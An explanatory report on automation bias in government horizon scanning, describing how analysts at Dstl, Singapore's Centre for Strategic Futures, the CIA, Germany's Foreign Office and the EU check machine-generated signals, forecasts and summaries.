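# Automation bias in government horizon scanning: how officials check machine-generated findings

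## What are horizon scanning and automation bias?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy, such as an unfamiliar livestock disease or a laboratory technique with military uses. Analysts used to do most of this searching by reading, but software now does much of it, and officials have to decide which of its findings to believe. They may decide wrongly because of automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence.

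In this report, a signal is a piece of evidence that may point to a change. A weak signal is early, sparse or ambiguous. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, stress the ambiguity, since it may be unclear what is changing or by how much. A flag is software's mark that an item, pattern or forecast is worth an official's attention. The reviewer is the analyst or official who checks a flag before it goes further, and the decision-maker is the minister or senior official who acts on the resulting assessment.

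Horizon scanning is widespread. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, some run by government units and others by international initiatives. Software appeals because there is so much to read. Analysts at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used to go through up to 800 articles a month for a "hit rate" of 1%, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a mid-2025 survey, conducted with the OECD, of 167 foresight specialists in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, and 60% of those users applied it to horizon scanning. The respondents came from professional networks and included people from companies,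 universities and charities, so the figures are only a rough guide to government offices.

### One item's path through a scan

*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) uses an oyster disease that worried the Australian government to show the route an item can take through horizon scanning. The chapter first appeared in 2020, so the software it describes is now old, but the stages have changed less.

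People set the scope of a scan before any software runs, choosing the subjects, places and time span. Miles and colleagues see little room for AI here because these choices depend on an organisation's goals and values. In Australia, for example, the scope was pests and diseases that might reach the country's farms and waters.

The next step is to collect information. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System (IBIS), for example, was a web application that gathered articles from trusted feeds and public web pages. It searched for broad words such as "outbreak" and "dead" as well as the names of particular diseases. One report it picked up concerned oyster herpes virus at a British farm. The choice of keywords matters because most searches of this kind find only what somebody thought to look for.

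Filtering removes unimportant items. In IBIS, registered experts promoted the articles they judged important and demoted the rest, with some help from machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples). Clustering then groups related items. The British farm had bought used equipment from a French farm struck by the disease, which on its own was only of local interest. Other material in IBIS showed that businesses ruined by the virus were selling their equipment abroad. Together, the items suggested a route by which the virus could spread.

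Scoring ranks what remains. A panel of experts can do it, marking each issue for novelty, plausibility and likely impact. Software can count instead. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, a test of how well AI systems spot early research trends, use a measure that is short enough to write down. For a candidate topic *c* within a larger field *M*, they compute for each year *y*

f_y(c; M) = n_y(c) / N_y(M)

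where n is the number of papers that support the topic and N is the number of papers in the field. A share that starts low and climbs steeply makes the topic a candidate weak signal.

An automated system flags an item when its score is high enough. A reviewer then reads the item, looks for support and decides whether it belongs in a briefing. In IBIS, people marked the items, and a daily email sent the marked items to other users. IBIS could produce up to five briefs a week. In this case the decision-makers acted, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

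The reviewer usually sees only the output of the last step. If a filter had discarded the report from the British farm, nothing on the screen would have shown that it was missing.

### Three kinds of output

Flags rest on different kinds of evidence, so a check that works for one can be useless for another. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, for example, begins with a scan that already combines patent analysis, crowd forecasting and generative AI.

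A retrieved document exists independently of the software that found it, so a reviewer can open it, see who published it and when, and find out whether five apparently separate reports all copy a sixth. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face. The tweet is unverified at first, but it may be the earliest in a series of signals. Checking a document mostly means checking its provenance, which analysts do routinely.

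A statistical forecast has no source to open, so a reviewer can only judge the model behind it. If a model puts the chance of a coup in some country within six months at 12%, the forecast may be sound whether or not a coup happens. The reviewer can examine the model's record over many past forecasts, the data that went into it, and whether the present case resembles the ones it learned from. The rarity of the event also matters, because even a good model's flags about very rare events can be mostly false.

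Text from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is hard to check because it looks like a document but lacks a document's traceable origins. Each sentence may restate a source faithfully, distort it, or have no source at all. Miles and colleagues want people with expertise to remove these fabrications, known as hallucinations. They also found a less obvious fault in 2024, when they asked Microsoft's Copilot about types of weak signal for disease outbreaks and then about signals that a disease would spread beyond its first outbreak. The two answers were practically identical. That was an early model, but checking was still difficult a year later, when practitioners in the World Economic Forum's survey complained that AI tools don't show their sources and reasoning, so that validation turns the work into an audit. To check this kind of output, the reviewer has to find and read the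 source for each claim.

A single flag can contain documents retrieved by a search, a language model's summary of them, and a probability. The reviewer has to check each one separately, because confirming that the documents are genuine does not show that the probability is accurate.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an experiment published in 1992 by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and three-quarters of them did. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the term as the errors people make when they rely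 on an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it.

These errors come in two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output. For example, the software flags a dozen articles saying that a country is stockpiling grain, and an analyst tells a minister so without opening any of them. All twelve repeat one mistaken news story. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer might miss a new cattle disease because local vets describe it in words that the search does not include, even though the vets' bulletin is unread in the reviewer's inbox.

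*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier in the 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

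The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They also did better with it overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. So an aid can raise the total score while creating errors that would rarely occur without it, and people can follow a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. But these were undergraduates watching gauges, with the correct reading always on the screen, and horizon scanners have no such gauge to check.

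Researchers disagree about the cause of automation bias. Skitka and Mosier argue that people follow the machine's cue because it saves mental effort. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in an influential 2010 synthesis, traced the bias to excessive trust in the system, along with complacency, the drop in attention that automation can cause. They argue that the bias grows when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. If that holds for scanning, "warn the embassy" is a riskier output than a list of articles. Separately from this dispute, Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence within reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of that evidence but follows the machine anyway. Requiring reviewers to open the sources could help with the weak form but might do little for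 the strong one.

Organisations also contribute to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines design, training and procedure as well as the individual user, and includes a case in which bias against the automation caused harm.

That opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. In a foreign ministry, a desk officer might ignore a conflict model for the rest of the year after it raises a false alarm in March, although its record is better than the officer's own. The error is not rare. In the question-answering experiments of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people passed up useful AI help on 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them on 1.7%. Quiz-like questions are very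 different from diplomacy, but a procedure that only makes officials more suspicious of machine advice could also do harm.

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following machine output as often as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. A reviewer might pass on shipping alerts after a light check, because nine in ten have proved right, but investigate every flag from a social media feed with a poor record. Reliance here refers to behaviour rather than to trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets a demanding standard for reliance, requiring people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepted everything from a very accurate system would get good results but fail this standard. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured such reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices.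 Such measurement also requires researchers to know which advice was wrong, so that they can count how often people accepted it.

### Why findings about the future resist checking

Reviewers can seldom check a horizon-scanning finding against a known answer, the way a doctor can check a doubtful mammogram with a biopsy. They have to judge whether the evidence is real and whether it means what the machine's output claims. In the oyster case, a laboratory could confirm the virus at the British farm, but testing those oysters could not show whether second-hand equipment would carry it to Australia, which had to be inferred.

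It is easy to confuse whether a document is genuine with whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it, because a genuine document makes the conclusion seem more credible. Substantiation means gathering enough independent evidence for a flag to justify a given action, and it has to address both questions. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without a check that could have detected an error, and a reviewer who confirms only that the links open comes close to it.

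It can even be hard to tell whether the evidence is real. Miles and colleagues note that most data are noisy, so a single odd reading rarely justifies an alarm, while a very striking one makes people suspect the data. They then look for more evidence, which may also be ambiguous. Asking other organisations does not help much either. According to Wintle and colleagues, researchers in 2010 asked 12 global conservation organisations about topics from the previous year's scan, and 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue. A reviewer who doubted the topic because it was unfamiliar would have dropped one of the scan's best findings.

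Feedback is slow, and by the time it arrives, the original reviewer may well have moved to another post. The same scan, which experts carried out by hand, listed 15 topics. A review about nine years later found that five had clearly grown in importance, six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Reviews like this are rare, and this one did not count the issues that the scan had missed, so it would not show omission errors.

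Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the wait by working backwards. They took 25 established topics in AI research and looked for the early work that had preceded them. A candidate had to start faint, rise roughly exponentially and keep its growth to the end of 2023. A scanning unit could have run those tests at the time, but not the last one, which required the candidate's share in 2024 to reach at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Even with hindsight, 125 candidates passed the numerical tests and only 66 signals survived expert review. The researchers then asked seven AI systems to name the signals using only evidence from before 2024. The best scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. Many of the wrong answers were plausible, which makes them hard for a reviewer to reject. The test covers only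 one field, though, and a system could lose marks for naming a real precursor that the reference list lacks.

This makes automation bias hard to recognise in horizon scanning. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the concept presupposes contrary evidence. A pilot shows the bias by following a bad instruction that visible instruments contradict, but not by following one when no conflicting information is available. A reviewer who accepts a flag about an event three years away often has no evidence against it. The fairer test is whether the reviewer relied on the system more than its track record warranted, which requires someone to have kept that record.

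A warning that works can also make that record harder to interpret. If oyster herpes virus never reaches Australia on second-hand equipment, officials can't tell from that alone whether the decontamination rule stopped it or the danger was small all along.

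## What do intelligence agencies and scanning units receive from machines, and who checks it?

To judge a scanning system's track record, an office must know both what the system passed on and what it discarded. Public descriptions of the systems in use in late 2026 include a few figures on the items passed on but almost none on the items discarded.

### Discovery and the articles nobody reads

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) now uses software for most of its initial reading. Its analysts were reading 800 articles a month and finding about eight (1%) worth acting on. The laboratory's Discovery project sorts more than 300,000 articles a month, all from publicly available academic and non-academic sources online.

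The team combined several methods, according to the Government Analysis Function. Topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they tend to share, divides millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics. A graph database, which stores papers as a network, helps to find those with only weak links to the rest, because a paper that belongs to no established group may be novel. The team also filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases. Language models assess documents against a range of criteria, using prompts the team wrote.

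With this system, analysts' hit rate has risen to "up to 40%". That is roughly the system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are real signals. At 40%, 800 articles would yield 320 hits instead of eight. But the case study gives neither the usual rate nor the number of articles analysts now read.

Analysts who know that a language model scored an article highly may also be readier to find it useful and count it as a hit. Part of the improvement would then be automation bias. Dstl could test for this by mixing in some low-scoring articles and hiding the scores from analysts. The case study mentions feedback from peer reviewers and international partners, but no test like this.

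Even a true 40% would not measure omission errors, since a system can be right about much of what it flags and still miss most of what matters. Measuring the misses is laborious. If analysts read 1,000 randomly chosen rejected articles and found nothing useful, a standard rule of thumb says the rate of useful articles among the rejects could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). With some 300,000 rejects a month, the system could be missing up to about 900 useful articles a month. The case study gives no such estimate.

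The list of key phrases could cause omissions, because a new development may not have a settled name yet. Another British team has worked on this problem. *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)*, from GSE Profession, the civil service's network of scientists and engineers, describes software that searches large amounts of text for emerging terminology and flags phrases for horizon scanners to investigate.

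In an undated tender for a science and technology intelligence platform, Dstl wanted software to "augment and direct" its specialists' judgement. Directing matters more, because specialists who see only what the software selects can still reach their own conclusions about it but have much less say over what they think about.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has its own text-mining tool, TIM (Tools for Innovation Monitoring), which draws on scientific publications, patents and records of EU-funded research. It produces counts and network maps that show, for example, which organisations work together on a technology. An analyst defines each topic with a search query. A colleague can read and rerun the query, which makes the result easier to check than a language model's score. However, rerunning a badly chosen query will give the same misleading picture.

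### Singapore starts with people

At Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a government foresight unit, people usually find the signals, and AI may then help to analyse them. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes this practice from inside the team, though its views are personal and not the centre's official position.

Staff collect signals from Substack newsletters, posts on X, videos on Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), workshops and conversations with other officials. Every Monday the whole team, including interns, spends an hour discussing what the signals might mean. At one meeting everyone brought a "weird" signal and tried to explain what made it weird. At other meetings they group signals, including some that look unrelated at first. For instance, Americans were attacking food delivery robots while people in China were booking fitness trainers who come to their homes. Both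 signals might point to a change in the services people want brought to them.

Some of these clusters become research projects, and others go to government teams as alerts. The centre has also worked with colleagues from outside the unit to rank the clusters.

The Monday meeting works as a kind of review, since colleagues can challenge an interpretation. It is better suited to testing what a signal means than whether the underlying story is true, and Tse describes no separate step for verifying the story. The post also doesn't include a count of how many past signals turned out to matter. Singapore's method avoids errors from an automated filter, but the people who choose which newsletters to read can also miss things.

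### Can AI recognise something new?

Because AI seems to underrate unfamiliar signals, Tse relies on people for them. Something that happened last week, or in only one town, barely appears in the data a model learned from. Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey similarly complained in mid-2025 that AI systems struggled to identify low-probability signals and potential disruptions because the systems were built on existing knowledge.

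Part of this argument is out of date. Current models can search the web and read articles published the same morning, so they can find events that were not in their training data. Discovery does not depend on a model's memory either, because its language models assess documents the pipeline supplies.

A model might read about a new event and still rank it too low. The AI systems in *BackTrend* did poorly at picking out early research trends, but that doesn't show people would do better. Most conservation organisations, for example, missed microplastics.

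The Singapore team concluded that "weird" is entirely relative, because a signal may be weird when it challenges an assumption, and people hold different assumptions. News of a cheap drone that can carry five kilos might be routine to a transport ministry and alarming to a prison service. A model could make this distinction if officials gave it a list of their office's assumptions, but the list would be incomplete because people often don't notice their own assumptions until something contradicts them.

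Software that sorts research into an existing list of topics can also hide a new field, because the list may have no topic for it and the software then has to put it under an older heading or leave it out. *Research Entity Extraction and Topic Detection from UKRI Grant Proposals* (Ruan, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from a project that aims to spot emerging research areas for UKRI, Britain's public research funder. It compares three methods of extracting and classifying the subjects of funding proposals, using 42 abstracts and the list of topics in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. One of the methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do.

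*Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that past technology forecasting generally went better when it combined data analysis with human judgement. Those efforts predate today's models, so they support using both but don't show which parts of the work people should do now. The claims that AI cannot spot novelty and that it can replace Singapore's Monday meeting are both unproven. An office could compare its staff with a current model by giving both the same month's material, recording what each picked out, and reviewing those choices a few years later.

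### OSIRIS and its layers of machine output

Intelligence agencies publish less about their tools. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Fortune (2024) that OSIRIS was the only large-scale use of a language model that the agency had disclosed. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works with publicly available information, developed OSIRIS and shares it with other American agencies.

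OSIRIS produces annotated summaries of unclassified material that is public or commercially available, and analysts can ask a chatbot for more detail. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Mulchandani would not name the companies whose models OSIRIS ran on, or say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

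The analyst who uses OSIRIS is also its reviewer. Ewbank (2024), who ran the CIA's digital innovation directorate until early 2024, stresses in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the system "does not produce analytic products" but helps specialists make sense of a mass of material. Their task is harder because, according to Ewbank, the material that OSIRIS summarises is itself the result of AI-powered workflows, and the CIA uses AI for sorting, translation and transcription.

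An analyst who opens the source behind a summary may therefore find another machine's output. Suppose a program transcribes a foreign broadcast and turns "fifteen trucks" into "fifty trucks". A summary of the transcript would match its source and still be wrong, and the analyst would have to check the recording to find out. Mulchandani told Bajak that analysts must know "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. Annotations help if they lead back to the original, but they don't show what a summary left out.

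An older CIA tool left more of the judgement to people. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that software used to alert analysts during off hours to developments that might be important. Because of secrecy, the alert could not describe what had happened, so analysts had to come in and read the evidence. With no machine conclusion to accept, they would make fewer commission errors, but the tool would not help when it failed to send an alert.

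Contractors also supply findings, and their published results are hard to interpret. In 2019 the company Rhombus Power looked for people and firms involved in illicit Chinese fentanyl trafficking, in an operation that a Defense Intelligence Agency official coordinated. According to Bajak, it found twice as many companies as human-only analysis and 400% more people. Bajak does not say how many of them turned out to have done nothing wrong, so the larger totals could reflect either better detection or a lower threshold for suspicion. Rhombus later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty, for another US government client. The invasion happened, but one correct prediction does not show how often the company is right.

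Reviewers also depend on the security of the systems they use. In November 2026 Volz, Pager and Barnes, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, reported a break-in at a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse open sources. They did not identify the system, and their sources described exposed information. If an intruder instead altered the material in such a system, an analyst could check a summary against its stored source and find no discrepancy.

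### The CIA's machine-written report

In a speech on 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and said it had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was written without human involvement, and that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico's reporting, calls the report "fully autonomous".

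These phrases don't make clear whether a person reviewed the report. "Without human involvement" could mean that nobody edited the text, that nobody chose the subject, or that nobody read the report before it went out. If an analyst read the finished version and could have stopped its release, the report had a reviewer even though a machine wrote every word. Neither Defense One nor Semafor identifies the report's subject, sources or readers, or gives any assessment of its accuracy.

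Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts. They would also help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules on matters such as sourcing and uncertainty. Government Executive (2026) reported that people would still be "looped into the process".

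This plan uses AI both to draft judgments and to compare them with the standards. If the same model or closely related models do both, they may make the same mistake in each step. A draft can also describe its sources correctly and express suitable uncertainty but still be wrong about the world, so comparing it with the standards would catch careless writing more readily than a false flag.

Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By September 2026 the agency was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, and Ellis said he wanted an "elite" and "minimal" workforce in five years. The agency also had its largest intake of operations officers in 20 years. But if machine output grows faster than the number of qualified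 reviewers, each flag will get less attention.

The CIA's leaders accept some risk of error in order to move faster. In mid-2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, argued that the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach" to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026: *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The agency can correct course only after someone notices the errors, which can take years in intelligence work.

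### What foresight practitioners distrust

Most people who scan for governments use simpler tools than Discovery. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 51% used off-the-shelf tools, 12% used customised ones and 32% used a mixture. Microsoft's Copilot was the most common product. Among those already using AI in foresight, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends and 63% to develop scenarios, slightly more than the share who used it for horizon scanning. When someone asks a general chatbot for emerging issues, it returns a list, usually without any record of the candidates it excluded.

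The most common complaint, raised by 30%, was about the quality and trustworthiness of the output. Another 12% mentioned transparency and the work of verification. A tenth pointed to bias and gaps in the data, including reliance on English-language, Western and historical material. For a foreign ministry, this reliance could lead to omission errors in the places where it has the fewest staff, since a local dispute may get no coverage in English until it has become a crisis.

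Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also prevent officials from putting sensitive internal documents into many tools. Without access to those documents, a tool may flag as new something the ministry has known about for a year, or fail to connect a public report with a private warning.

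These percentages show what practitioners were worried about in mid-2025, but not how often the tools were wrong or how many mistakes people caught. The paper recommends verification procedures for fact-checking and suggests using different AI tools in parallel to check results. Using several tools would help most when they make different mistakes, because two chatbots that rely on the same mistaken article may both repeat its error.

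The OECD review of 129 scanning exercises lists AI-enabled analytics among the advances in method, but it also finds that early signals are difficult to interpret and that robust standards are needed. *Scan of scans*, a project at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, gathered 64 openly available technology scans from 2020 to 2025 for the review. Because those scans are public, researchers could check later which topics grew in importance. They would learn much less about the topics each scan rejected, unless the scanners had kept their working lists.

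### Who checks, and how many errors they find

People are involved in nearly all these arrangements, usually without a description of what they do. Analysts judge the articles that Discovery selects, specialists question OSIRIS, and, according to the Decoder's account of Ellis's speech, people at the CIA will continue to make the important decisions. These descriptions don't show whether reviewers open the original sources, how long the review takes, or what happens when reviewers disagree with the machine.

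Some of these rules may not exist yet. According to a June 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, Ellis has said that analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces. The unsettled questions it lists include how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how to tell it apart from human judgement. The commentary also reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Foresight offices are not much further ahead with written rules. Only 27% of the AI users in the World Economic Forum's survey reported formal ethical guidelines, and such guidelines may not include a procedure for checking findings.

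The Cipher Brief commentary also says that an analyst may receive a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources, or for approval. Part of that wait is time spent checking the finding, though it will look like waste to anyone trying to speed up the system. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. This worry about automation bias is informed, but the article doesn't measure how often it happens at the CIA.

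Among the public accounts of Discovery, Singapore's meetings, OSIRIS and the CIA's co-workers, only the one about Discovery includes any measure of accuracy, which is the hit rate for articles that got through. Knowing how often reviewers reject flags would reveal little by itself. A 2% rejection rate could result from an excellent system or from reviewers approving nearly everything they saw. To tell the difference, an agency would need to know which flags were wrong and how many of those its reviewers had stopped.

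## How do foreign ministries treat computer-generated crisis warnings?

Foreign ministries publish more than intelligence agencies do about how a computer's warning reaches a decision-maker, but no ministry appears to have published how often its reviewers accept, reject or correct those warnings. The best-documented cases are Germany's Federal Foreign Office (the Auswärtiges Amt) and the European Union. In both, observers complain more about officials ignoring warnings than about officials following them blindly.

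### PREVIEW and the quarterly list

Germany's Foreign Office developed PREVIEW to find countries where political, economic or social tensions might turn violent. The Bundesregierung's *Geplantes Analysesystem der Abteilung S des Auswärtigen Amts* (2018), a government answer to parliament, lists 41 public data sources for the first phase, mostly from international organisations and research institutes. Machine-learning models use such data to make forecasts. According to Mangelsdorf's *KI in der Krisenfrüherkennung* (2020), a slide presentation from inside the ministry, the models mainly forecast deaths in conflict at the time.

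Mangelsdorf also warns that PREVIEW does not use causal models. Suppose the forecast for a country worsens after food prices rise. Higher prices may have increased the risk of violence, or they may only tend to occur in the same places and years as violence. A desk officer can't tell from the forecast whether lowering food prices would reduce the risk.

The German Foreign Office required its software's forecasts to be transparent and reproducible, according to the Bundesregierung's *Krisenfrüherkennung des Auswärtigen Amts* (2019). If a reviewer suspects a data error, a colleague can rerun the forecast and look for it. But getting the same result again doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

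By mid-2021, PREVIEW was mainly a dashboard of public data. *Crisis Early Warning* (Bressan 2021), an article by a researcher at a Berlin think tank, reports that a forecasting model set up with a contractor's help also produced a quarterly list of countries with high potential for violence.

The ministry's analysts combined forecasts with their own qualitative assessment in a single product, which they sometimes condensed into a map. Mangelsdorf notes that users like maps and want products that are quick to produce and easy to grasp. However, a merged product can hide the analyst's review. If a map shows a country in dark red, the reader can't tell whether the analyst agreed with the model's result, corrected it, or had no opinion and left it unchanged.

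PREVIEW's products were also open to all Foreign Office staff posted abroad, according to the Bundesregierung's *Unterstützung in der Heuschreckenplage*, an answer from September 2020, so a diplomat could compare a forecast with what local contacts were saying. The forecasts also went to a working group of several ministries, which met every quarter to discuss the next 24 months and sent recommendations to a more senior coordination group. None of these documents sets out what happens when an embassy's assessment differs from the model's forecast.

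In the same answer, the government told parliament that the PREVIEW concept had proved itself and had cost about €50 million so far. As evidence, it cited the relevance of the products and the use of the forecasts in crisis-prevention meetings. It gave no figures on how many forecasts were right or how many changed anybody's mind.

### A pilot that counted its errors

The PREVIEW unit took part in one project with a published error count, but the project forecast United Nations votes rather than crises. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes the pilot. To predict which states would change their position when a resolution came up again, the researchers trained a model on more than 20 years of General Assembly votes and on facts about each state, such as its type of government and the organisations it belonged to.

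The researchers' worked example was a Russian-led resolution on cybercrime, which Germany and its allies opposed in 2018 and 2019. For the second vote, the model flagged 37 states as likely to change their vote. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea because it was plainly implausible that any of them would change. Of the remaining 34 states, 21 changed their vote. So did 19 states that were not on the list.

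The list was useful, since picking 34 of the 193 member states at random would have found only about seven of the 40 that changed their behaviour. The human check helped much less. It removed only three of the 16 wrong flags, the three that anyone who follows the news could have spotted. It corrected none of the 19 omissions, because the researchers were reviewing a list that did not contain them.

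Diplomats might have done better than the model. SWP suggests that an experienced one would have noticed, for example, that states tend to vote with their regional group. But the researchers made their corrections after the result was public, an advantage a real reviewer would not have had. SWP also did not compare the model with diplomats' own forecasts, so it is unclear whether a diplomat who ignored the list would have been showing algorithm aversion or good judgment.

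The researchers judged the forecasts "not yet satisfactory", and the model is now several years old. The result is also a poor guide to crisis warning. A fifth of states changed their vote, but new wars are much rarer, so a larger share of warnings would be false even if the model were equally accurate.

### Embassy reports become data

The Foreign Office has since separated the platform behind PREVIEW from the crisis work and renamed it PLAIN, according to *Facilitate risk management through generative AI on Edge environment at scale* (2024), a presentation published by eu-LISA, an EU technology agency. All German federal ministries can now use it. *PLAIN 2.0* (Mangelsdorf, 2026) identifies Mangelsdorf as the head of the programme and the Foreign Office's chief data scientist. Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned technology company, lists monitoring political crises among the platform's uses.

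In December 2025 the German foreign ministry published a new digital strategy, *Bessere Außenpolitik durch digitale Unterstützung*. In it, the ministry promises "data-based recommendations for action" and describes the reports from its roughly 230 missions abroad as a treasure that AI can help to unlock. The strategy doesn't mention PREVIEW or any procedure for reviewing the recommendations. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that people defer more to a machine that recommends an action, a review procedure matters more for these recommendations than it did for a dashboard.

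PREVIEW's public data gave desk officers something to compare with embassy reports. A model that uses those reports as data can instead repeat the embassy's mistakes. If an embassy mistakes an army pay dispute for a coup plot, the model may raise its estimate of a coup, and the desk officer then sees two warnings based on the same mistake. The officer would need to know which reports the model had used before treating its warning as independent evidence.

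At a panel in Delhi in February 2026, the Foreign Office data scientist Raphael Leuner described more modest uses, such as tools that help diplomats get through "huge piles of documents" before negotiations (Digital Watch, *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy*, 2026). His team works inside the ministry and builds tools, mostly from open-source software, with the people who will use them. That should make it easier for a diplomat to report a bad summary to someone who can fix it.

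Norman Schulz, a diplomat in the ministry's AI and digital technologies staff, told the same panel that humans would continue to make the decisions. He also hoped that Germany would not write its diplomatic reports using only AI, because every report would then be the same. But a minister can make a decision from a summary that nobody has checked, so human decision-making is a check on the machine only if someone has examined the material behind the summary.

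Checking was also a concern at the 2025 Symposium on Crisis Early Warning in Berlin, which the ministry organised with a research centre at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports that participants wanted model results to come with their assumptions and uncertainties. Participants in a seminar on hybrid threats concluded that signs of cyber activity rarely give enough warning on their own, and that analysts should compare them with satellite images, intelligence reports and other evidence. People in another seminar worried about AI-generated noise and the decline of local journalism. Both trends make a reviewer's job harder, because there are more false reports to check and fewer local reporters who could confirm or deny them.

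More than 120 officials, researchers and others, many of whom work on early warning, attended the symposium. Their agreement that human judgement remains essential is a fair guide to professional opinion, but the symposium did not test how well that judgement catches errors.

### How the European Union chooses its priority countries

The EU has described its procedure in more detail than Germany has. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) sets out the steps as revised in September 2023.

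The yearly cycle begins with the Global Conflict Risk Index, a statistical model run by the Joint Research Centre. It ranks countries outside the EU by their risk of violence over the next one to four years, using public data on factors such as repression, inequality, infant mortality and past conflict. Countries already at war rank highest, because recent violence is the best predictor of further violence.

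The index cannot account for very recent events, such as a new military alliance, so staff then add assessments from the EU's intelligence centre. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), also writes horizon-scanning notes that look about six months ahead, using media monitoring and expert briefings. Bressan gives the escalation of violence in Sudan in April 2023 as an example of a fast-moving situation that such scanning could alert officials to in advance.

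The results go to directors in the EEAS and the European Commission, who choose ten priorities for prevention from a list of 20 cases. (A diagram in the same paper shows 20 priorities, with up to five more on request.) The directors consider the EU's influence and interests in each country and what other organisations are already doing there. They then inform the member states.

Specialists study each chosen country in depth, and EU staff travel there. They draw up an action plan and follow its progress for about two years. Officials can drop a country from the cycle if it becomes less of a priority.

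The directors can overrule the index even when they find no fault in it. Suppose a country ranks eighth and does not make the final list. A regional expert may have persuaded the directors that the data was out of date, or they may have accepted the warning but decided that the EU had no influence there. Only in the first case did they reject the warning itself. An office that recorded both cases as "not selected" could not work out how often its staff rejected good machine advice. Outsiders know even less, because the EU does not publish the list of priorities.

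The staff have good reason to depart from the index. It predicts violence poorly in places with no recent conflict in or around them. It is also built around civil wars, and a great power's decision to invade a neighbour, as Russia did in Ukraine, depends on different factors. A reviewer who relies on a low ranking in such cases makes an omission error.

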